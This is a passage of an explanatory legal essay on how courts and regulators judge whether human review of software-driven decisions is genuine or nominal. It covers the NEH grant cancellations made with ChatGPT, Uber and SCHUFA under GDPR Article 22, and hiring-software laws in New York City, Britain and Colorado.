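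Judge McMahon did not rule on the claim closest to that issue. The plaintiffs had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering them individually, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions. She did not decide this claim because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear it, and because winning it would have brought the plaintiffs nothing more.

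All three violations would have remained if Fox had never opened ChatGPT, but had read every application and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons. If McDonald had instead barely looked at a list drawn up with ChatGPT on neutral criteria, but had approved it freely, there would have been no constitutional violations and no finding that DOGE had taken over his role. The grant holders would then have needed another legal argument, such as the one the judge left undecided or the statutory limits on cancelling grants.

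In *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the law firm Sidley reads the decision as suggesting that "nominal" human involvement may offer only limited protection. It advises companies to control who writes prompts, document meaningful review and tell decision-makers how an AI-generated analysis was produced. The facts of the case support this as management advice, because an undefined term, unread applications and an uninformed chairman all made the cancellations worse.

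As a statement of legal duty, it goes further than the court did. The judge used those failures as evidence of who had decided and on what grounds, and did not announce a general duty to supervise AI. The constitutional limits she applied bind the government but generally not private companies, which also do not need an Act of Congress to delegate decisions. A person challenging a company's nominal review would need another source of law. The patients suing Cigna, for example, relied on their health plans' wording and a California statute.

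### Prompts and outputs as evidence

The plaintiffs could not have proved all this at the start. In a preliminary ruling in July 2025, Judge McMahon found that they were likely to win on the First Amendment but had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. She had not yet seen the detailed evidence of DOGE's role and did not know about ChatGPT's role.

The government first produced 27 documents as the administrative record, the material that the decision-makers had considered. Those documents did not show who had selected the grants or by what criteria. In December 2025 the judge ordered the government to search more widely, including in DOGE's files, and to make officials available for questioning under oath. It then produced about 3,700 more documents. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports in *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*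 that the government withheld another 96 as privileged until the judge ordered their release in February 2026. She later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first 27 documents as complete.

The new material allowed the plaintiffs to reconstruct the decisions. The prompt showed what Fox had asked ChatGPT, and the outputs gave its reason for classifying each grant. The spreadsheets that Fox used to select grants and sent to McDonald showed that Fox had copied those reasons word for word. Emails recorded McDonald's objections and his belief that the decision was DOGE's. The signed letters alone would have suggested that McDonald had made the decisions.

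Sidley advises companies to assume that courts may order them to disclose prompts and outputs. Such records can also help an organisation whose reviewers do their jobs. A file showing that a reviewer opened the application, questioned the software's answer and changed the result would be much better evidence of review than a signature.

Some of the evidence in this case no longer exists. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal, which can delete messages automatically. According to the Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs said that McDonald set his messages to disappear within days and that Cavanaugh used the app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards" that counted cancelled grants. Judge McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused to impose sanctions. The plaintiffs had won without the messages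 and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. The loss could have mattered much more in a case with fewer surviving emails.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026 to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Clearinghouse. On 5 August, Judge McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5 per cent of the grant money in case the plaintiffs' lawyers win a share as fees.

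The appeal could be decided on issues that have little to do with ChatGPT. The government argued that disputes over grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the United States. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 give that argument some support, although Judge McMahon explained why she thought they did not cover constitutional claims. The Supreme Court has also "strictly limited" lawsuits that accuse officials of acting without statutory authority when no specific law provides for the suit. A higher court could therefore reverse the ruling on authority without disagreeing about who chose the grants.

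### When courts look behind a signature

Courts usually start by presuming that officials have properly carried out their duties, including when they sign a decision, unless there is clear evidence that they have not. The Supreme Court stated this rule, known as the presumption of regularity, in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The presumption is practical because agency heads rely on staff for most of their work and could do little else if they had to prove that they had personally considered every document they signed.

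The limits of that trust come partly from the Morgan cases, a series of Supreme Court rulings between 1936 and 1941. They concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture setting maximum charges at the Kansas City stockyards. In the first ruling, the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official responsible for a decision must consider the evidence and arguments, although assistants may sift and analyse them first.

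It then emerged that the Secretary had read only parts of the long record and had relied heavily on written arguments and conversations with his staff. In 1938 the Court struck down his order because the affected businesses had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. It declined to examine how thoroughly he had read the evidence. In the last case, in 1941, it said that lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge about his. The Morgan cases require an official to consider the evidence but make it hard to prove that he did not.

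*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed such proof in limited circumstances. If officials explained their decision when they made it, a court needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before it questions them about their reasoning. Without that explanation, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) applied this exception to a cabinet member. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. Judge McMahon relied on this case in explaining why the NEH's first 27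 documents were not enough.

In the census case, the dispute was about whether Ross had given his real reason, not whether he had made the decision. The NEH plaintiffs questioned whether the official named on the letters had decided at all. A court can often establish that without exploring what was in his mind, by looking at who drew up the list, who could change it and whose view prevailed when people disagreed. The emails showed all three, and because the law named a particular official to make the decision, it mattered that someone else had taken his place.

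A Canadian court reached the opposite result in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). A visa officer had refused a man a work permit, and he argued that the decision was the product of artificial intelligence because the immigration department used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that helps officers process applications in bulk. The department says that Chinook does not use AI or make decisions. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision, so he considered the use of AI irrelevant to whether the procedure was fair. He also held that the refusal was reasonable.

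Both judges attributed the result to people. In New York this made the government answerable for ChatGPT's classifications, while in Canada it was partly why the court upheld the refusal. Justice Brown's ruling does not establish that every officer using Chinook gives each application a meaningful review. An applicant who suspects that an officer did not would have trouble proving it, because Canadian courts normally review such decisions on the written record, without the extensive discovery available in American lawsuits. When the NEH plaintiffs had only the government's first account to work with, they too failed to show that someone other than the chairman was probably in charge.

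## Uber drivers and German credit scores: when European courts call a decision automated

The patients and grant holders who suspected that nobody had really reviewed their cases first had to find a law under which human review mattered. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes alone. If a company says a person approved the decision, a court may have to work out whether that person did enough to take it outside Article 22.

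### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision about an individual that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. The processing may include profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, behaviour or finances.

Regulators treated the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, although its wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, might suggest that people have to object first. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) traces how regulators came to this reading. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, later agreed with them.

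The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must provide human intervention afterwards to anyone who asks, and let them give their side and contest the result.

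A company that can show a human made the decision doesn't need these exceptions or have to grant these extra rights. It also avoids fines for breaching Article 22, which can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It may also have to explain less, because in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the Article 15(1)(h) right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 upheld a request for such information about a process that was not fully automated.

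In guidelines revised in February 2018 (WP251), the EU's national data protection authorities warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" to escape the prohibition. Their example was an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result. Under the guidelines, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The authorities also told companies to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

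The benefits caseworker would probably fail this test because she lacks both the authority and the file. But WP251 sets no minimum review time or override rate, and it does not bind courts, so a court still has to decide what evidence shows that a reviewer had real influence.

### Uber's fraud team

Uber accused several drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and deactivated their accounts. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021), Uber suspected some of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and accused others of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

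Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. The program applied dozens of rules, and a specialist team then investigated each alert. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's information, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

On paper, this was a stronger check than most of those described so far. The two reviewers were specialists, had instructions to look beyond the alert and could dismiss it, and either could prevent a deactivation. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description and found that the human intervention had been meaningful.

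On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers in the case. It looked for signs that the team had followed the procedure, rather than accepting a description of it. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the ruling, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced these decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.

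According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also had no examples from other cases of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide whether to keep or close the account. It had no figures for such cases. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber had also told users in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people for fraud, which was hard to reconcile with its defence. Its messages to the three drivers did not mention any specific conduct. Biber notes that the court also took into account that the team worked in Kraków, Poland. That seems weak evidence by itself, since a reviewer in another country can still read a file. The missing case records matter more, because they could have shown whether the team ever cleared a driver whom the software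 had flagged.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. But an interview is only a formality if the interviewer has no power to clear the driver, and a reviewer who never speaks to the driver might still do a careful job from trip records. The court's use of contact with the driver as a sign of genuine review is sensible when there is little other evidence, but a company could learn to stage such contact with little effort.

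The two Amsterdam courts heard much the same account of the fraud team, so the result depended largely on how much proof they expected from Uber. Drivers cannot see how Uber's reviewers work, but under the appeal court's approach, a company that relies on human reviewers has to show what they did. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth have had to litigate for years to get that kind of information.

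### What Uber had to disclose, and what it cost

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors went into the decisions and how much weight each carried in general. The drivers also had a right to the personal data behind the deactivations, so they could check it. Uber had argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. Metikoš explains that the court rejected a complete refusal because Uber could have disclosed part of the information and still protected its secrets.

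In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the drivers. It set the penalties at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union that supported the case. ADCU said Uber had mostly supplied more details about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing meaningful about the automated part. The court found Uber's explanation to the third driver sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

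Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. Ola's system automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings, and in 2021 the District Court classified those deductions as fully automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. Uber won its case in the same month because the court believed its description of a human review.

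On appeal, the Ola drivers sought information about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated rides. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, a central question was whether these processes significantly affected drivers. In the Uber deactivation case, the effect was clear because the drivers had lost their income from the app, so the dispute was about the reviewers. The Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in both cases. It also treated Uber's automated ride allocation and pricing as Article 22 decisions, although the District Court had held in 2021 that matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers enough to qualify.

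That broader finding has led to a much larger claim on behalf of drivers in seven countries. The Dutch foundation WIE International alleges in its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without any human intervention. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in its Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has yet tested these figures. If Uber does set fares this way, it could hardly argue that a person reviewed them, since no one could plausibly approve the fare for every ride.

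### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and automatically suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The French authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention".

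Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has appealed the fine, which it called disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

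PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. The fine shows how much a company may stand to lose if it cannot say that a human decided. But it does not show how regulators would punish a nominal review, because the authority found that there was no review at all. The Court of Appeal's 2023 case was harder, because Uber could at least point to a team.

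The Dutch authority has started to address that question in draft guidance, which it opened for consultation in March 2025. It argued that reviewers must have genuine power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. A reviewer who has formal authority to overrule the system but never does so, even when it is plainly wrong, would therefore fall short.

### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

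In the Uber case, the court asked whether people near the end of the process had influenced the result. A case about German credit scores concerned an earlier stage. It involved SCHUFA, a private credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses.

A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

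This division of labour could have left OQ with no one to hold to account. The bank could say that a human had made the decision if an employee approved the refusal, and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice, where Advocate General Priit Pikamäe gave an advisory opinion in March 2023. He argued that a score could predetermine a bank's answer to such an extent that the bank's own decision became "purely formal". He thought the effect on applicants mattered most, and that it began when the agency evaluated them.

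The Court of Justice ruled similarly on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. It held that the automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They said a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 and leave a gap in people's protection.

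Suppose a bank employee receives 100 loan applications with low scores and refuses 98 of them. Under the approach in the Uber case, a court would ask what she read and whether she could have approved the loans. After *SCHUFA*, it can also look at how the bank generally uses scores and conclude that most of the applications were decided before she opened them. The credit agency then needs an exception to the prohibition on automated decisions and owes the applicants an explanation, even though it never refused anyone a loan.

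The bank's own refusal may also be a solely automated decision if the employee's approval is nominal. Regulators have acted against businesses that use scores as well as those that produce them. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice gave no percentage, and a high refusal rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The employee may just follow the score, or she may examine each applicant's income and debts and usually reach the same answer. To tell which, a court would need to check whether any applicants with poor scores but strong finances got a loan.

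The judgment's wording differs between English and German, which adds to the doubt. In English, the test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the German version, which is the authentic one because German was the language of the case, the test is whether the contract depends on the score *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisively". The German test seems somewhat harder to meet, because a lender could give a score a lot of weight without it deciding many cases.

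Neiling (2026) turns the criterion into a practical check for organisations. They first consider whether a decision is already largely prepared by the time a person sees it, and then whether they have enough staff for the job. The check is useful because it connects the score's influence with the reviewer's working conditions, but whoever applies it must still judge what counts as "largely".

Credit agencies calculate a score before they know how a customer will use it. The same score might determine one bank's decision and have little effect on another's, so whether the agency has made an automated decision depends on what the bank does. The agency could ask its customers to promise not to rely too heavily on the score, but like Uber's protocols, such a promise would show little about what happens in practice.

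Authorities have nevertheless applied the ruling outside banking. The Austrian data protection authority decided a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). PPC Land reports that the authority found automated credit scoring unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025.

### The explanation a person can demand

Once a score counts as a decision, the person it describes can ask how the agency arrived at it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice set out what the answer must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet for the logic behind the check.

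The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The company might instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different outcome. For example, a customer who learns that moving house less often would have raised her score enough to change the outcome can check whether the agency has her addresses right.

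Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they cannot decide alone whether those secrets justify withholding information. They must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's right to know. The ruling rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar position two years earlier, but the Court of Justice went further by specifying who should settle the dispute.

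Such an explanation can help show that a human review was only nominal. If the factors in the score account for the whole decision and nobody can name anything the reviewer added, it becomes hard to argue that a human decided. The customer still has to show that there was an automated decision. In a case before Austria's highest administrative court, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a company asked whether the right to an explanation requires a specific Article 22 decision about the person. The lower court had found that the credit score was a decisive factor in how the customer would be treated.

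### The counsellors at the Austrian job centre

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm that estimated job seekers' chances on the labour market. It placed them in a high, medium or low group, which affected the kinds of support they could get. A counsellor had the final say on the classification. This case is harder than Uber's because the counsellors met job seekers as part of their ordinary work and were explicitly allowed to disagree with the software.

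The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban a few months later. In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, the highest administrative court overturned that ruling and required a new examination. Under the new test, the algorithm's estimate could itself be the decision if counsellors relied on it heavily enough, even though they had the final say.

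On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS and found no breach of the GDPR. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* gives the court's reasons. The AMS trained its counsellors to assess job prospects independently and authorised them to correct the algorithm's value when they disagreed. The counsellors were responsible for the assessment and always interviewed the job seeker first.

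These are good reasons. The interview gives the counsellor information that the algorithm lacks, such as an illness or an imminent job offer. Holding the interview first also lets her form a view before she sees the estimate, unless the estimate is already on her screen during the interview.

The Austrian court accepted the kind of evidence that had failed to persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The fact that counsellors were trained and allowed to make corrections does not show how often they actually moved someone into another group when they were busy. The courts differed partly because Uber had already closed the drivers' accounts and should have had records of how its team worked, while the AMS system never reached the planned nationwide use.

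Nobody is likely to find out how the counsellors would have behaved. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had to delete all the data connected with the algorithm and that the project is over despite the court victory. The ruling still gives other public bodies a model for keeping an algorithm outside Article 22. If they copy the training and the interviews but give counsellors five minutes per person, a later court would have good grounds to decide differently.

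The law may change before many such cases arise. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that under the proposal a company could automate a decision fully even if a human could have made it. That would weaken one motive for nominal review, because a company that can lawfully let software decide has less need to put an employee's name on the result. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, predicted in its *DSB Newsletter* (2025) that the European Parliament and the member states would negotiate over the wider package for at least two to three years. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version of the article.

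## Hiring software in New York City, Britain and Colorado

Employers often use software to score or rank job applicants. A recruiter then sees the ranking, reads some of the applications and decides whom to interview. Lawmakers regulating this software have to decide how much the recruiter's role should matter. New York City in effect lets employers judge that for themselves. In Britain, the answer depends on whether a person had real influence over each decision. Colorado presumes that the software influenced the outcome unless the employer has evidence to the contrary.

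### New York City lets employers classify themselves

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion. Before using such software, an employer must get an independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

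The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection define that phrase narrowly. It applies only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by a person. If a recruiter gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight, the law does not apply.

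Few recruiters could say exactly how much weight they gave a score, a CV and a conversation. An employer can therefore decide, in good faith or bad, that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has decided this.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were following the law. Their 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. They found bias audits from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

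These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, some may have decided that their recruiters' role meant the law did not cover it, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which the researchers call "null compliance". The count of notices is even weaker evidence, because an employer may send its notice by post or email instead of putting it online.

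The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8, and nearly all the audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result can drop the tool, or decide that the law never covered it, and publish nothing, so the published audits probably give too flattering a picture.

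Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also blamed the law's definitions. The law did not make clear which tools it covered, so auditors, software vendors and employers had decided for themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants.

Enforcement has done little to correct this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department. City staff had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but when the auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

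Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly for this law. An applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software ranked her, so the employers that ignore the law most completely are the least likely to attract complaints. Even if the city fixed its helpline and trained its inspectors, they would still have to prove how much weight a company's recruiters gave to a score, and the law gives employers no reason to record that.

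### Britain and the candidates nobody reads

Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The EU's Article 22 has no such definition. An employer cannot avoid the British definition by giving the software's score slightly less weight than another factor. Someone must have been able to change the decision before it took effect, and must have had the authority, discretion and competence to do so.

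Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looked at how employers were using software to recruit. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of the employers it dealt with thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that the software was often making the decisions. Managers with many applications concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to look at the answers, or even the scores, of candidates further down.

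The ICO describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, although the manager could read their answers and clicked the button to reject them.

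Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the tool rates 50 of them green, 150 amber and 300 red. The manager spends five minutes on each green application, invites ten of the candidates to interview and turns down the other 40. The employer could cite those 40 rejections as proof that its manager does not simply follow the tool. They would be good evidence of that for the green applications, but would prove nothing about the 300 red ones.

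A manager who reads only the shortlist can catch weak candidates whom the tool overrated, but not strong candidates whom it underrated. Nobody opens the applications of those strong candidates, even though they have the most reason to want a human review. The employer is unlikely to discover the mistake later, since it never sees how they would have done the job.

For this reason the ICO looks at the decision about each candidate separately. One recruitment round can contain human decisions about the top-rated candidates and automated decisions about everyone else. An override rate for the whole round would hide this difference. In the example, the manager overrode the tool's rating in 40 of 500 cases (8 per cent), all of them involving green candidates.

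For fit scores and the recommendations based on them, the ICO rejects the argument that people already contributed their judgement when they configured the tool, by choosing how much weight to give to qualities such as adaptability. Configuration happens long before a particular person applies, so it cannot alter the decision about that person. Some employers might make this argument, and Cigna's supporters could say something similar about the doctors who wrote its list of acceptable diagnoses.

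These findings describe the employers the ICO engaged with and do not measure how common the practice is across Britain. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. That is some sign that the practice is widespread, though the survey relied on self-reporting.

An employer that hires in the way the case study describes has two lawful choices. It can have someone give every candidate meaningful consideration. At five minutes each, 500 applications would take nearly 42 hours, which is much of the time the software was supposed to save. Or it can admit that the software decides and apply the safeguards in Article 22C. It must then tell candidates about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

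The reform generally permits automated decisions with these safeguards, although stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data. An employer that still claims human involvement may want to avoid dealing with requests from rejected candidates, or may honestly believe that a manager with a dashboard is enough. The ICO's findings suggest that this mistaken belief is common.

The ICO has not set a minimum reading time. Its example of good practice is a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, also has access to CVs, and makes a decision about each person. Stakeholders told the ICO that they found it hard to show that a review was more than a token, and the office published draft guidance on the question for consultation. An employer that follows the example may still struggle to prove it without some record of what its recruiters read.

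### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law covers hiring, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but it has wide exemptions. Most of it does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, including health insurers, except as employers, so it would do little for a Colorado patient refused treatment through a system like PxDx.

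The law's duties depend on whether software "materially influenced" a decision. The software's output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. This threshold is much lower than New York City's, because a score that carries less weight than an interview can still affect who gets the job.

Human review does not automatically exempt a decision from the law. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) argues that a tool's output will matter in most cases, because an employer would otherwise have no reason to use it. That is a sensible starting point, but an employer might buy software for one stage of recruitment and its managers might ignore the scores at the next.

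The legislature authorised the attorney general to clarify the threshold through rules, including presumptions, and the Colorado Department of Law adopted those rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes Rule 6.2, under which the state presumes material influence if the software produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer looked at it before or during the decision. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning the law takes it as true unless the other side produces evidence against it.

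In New York City, an employer can argue that the law does not apply because a recruiter considered the score alongside other things. In Colorado, contrary to what many employers expect, the law applies because the recruiter saw the score, and the employer has to show that her own work determined the outcome.

The adopted rule seems stricter than the October draft. Under that draft, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*, the presumption applied when a decision-maker saw the output and then made a decision that matched it. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, does not require the two to match. The employer can now offer a decision that went against the software as evidence.

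A presumption that applies only when someone looks at the output would not cover the 300 red candidates if the manager never opened their part of the list. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that the rules also cover software that filters or narrows the information a decision-maker considers, and software that decides without meaningful human involvement. It gives the example of an employer that ranks several hundred applicants and mainly interviews the ones at the top.

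The October draft treated employers that use recruitment agencies similarly. If an agency's software produces a shortlist and the employer hires from it, the employer is still responsible for complying with the law, though its contract can require the agency to help. Otherwise an employer could say that its managers had never seen a score, much as German banks and SCHUFA could each say the other was responsible.

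### What an employer has to prove

An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently analyzed substantial information other than the software's output. It can also show that this person had enough time, expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct her own review, and it can produce decisions that departed from the software's recommendations.

Most of this list addresses the failures that turn an approval step into a formality. The employer of the caseworker with 240 benefit claims would have almost nothing on it to offer. European regulators had asked about a reviewer's authority, competence and the information they considered. Colorado's rules also include the reviewer's time, which neither Article 22A nor the ICO's short test mentions.

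In a hiring example in the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

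The manager in the first version has done nearly everything one could ask, but the employer may still fail if nobody kept notes. Notes are the only part of the manager's work that an outsider can check afterwards, though requiring them may seem harsh to a small company with a conscientious manager. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's account of its fraud team because the same kind of record was missing. Companies measured how quickly recruiters worked, and Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes that he cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision.

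Evidence that managers disagree with the tool needs more caution. Few disagreements may only mean that the tool is good, and an employer with careless managers could tell them to reject a highly ranked candidate now and then so that the file shows some disagreement. Disagreements are more convincing when the record explains them, for instance by noting that a candidate's portfolio was much better than her score suggested.

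The list does not mention when managers see the score. If a manager writes down her assessment of a candidate before opening the score, the presumption still applies, because she looks at the score before making a final decision. But her dated notes would be some of the best evidence an employer could have that the analysis was independent.

Senate Bill 26-189 excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary can still influence a hiring decision without giving a score, because a manager may reject a candidate if it leaves out the strongest part of the application. The exclusion keeps ordinary office software out of the law, but it will be hard to distinguish a summary from an evaluation when the same model can write both.

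An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids the law's notices and review requests for that decision, but it may decide that rebutting is not worth the trouble. For a company with 500 applicants, sending the notices and handling the requests could be cheaper than documenting an independent analysis of each applicant. As in Britain, the company can then admit that software mattered and keep using it.

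### The review after a rejection

When covered software contributes to a rejection, the employer must send the candidate an explanation within 30 days that covers the software's role. If the candidate asks for more information, the employer must provide it within 15 days. The candidate can also ask for inaccurate personal data to be corrected and for a person to review the decision. The employer has 10 days to confirm that request and 45 days to complete the review, and the rules forbid using AI to help with it. The 10- and 45-day periods follow California's privacy law, according to the American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026).

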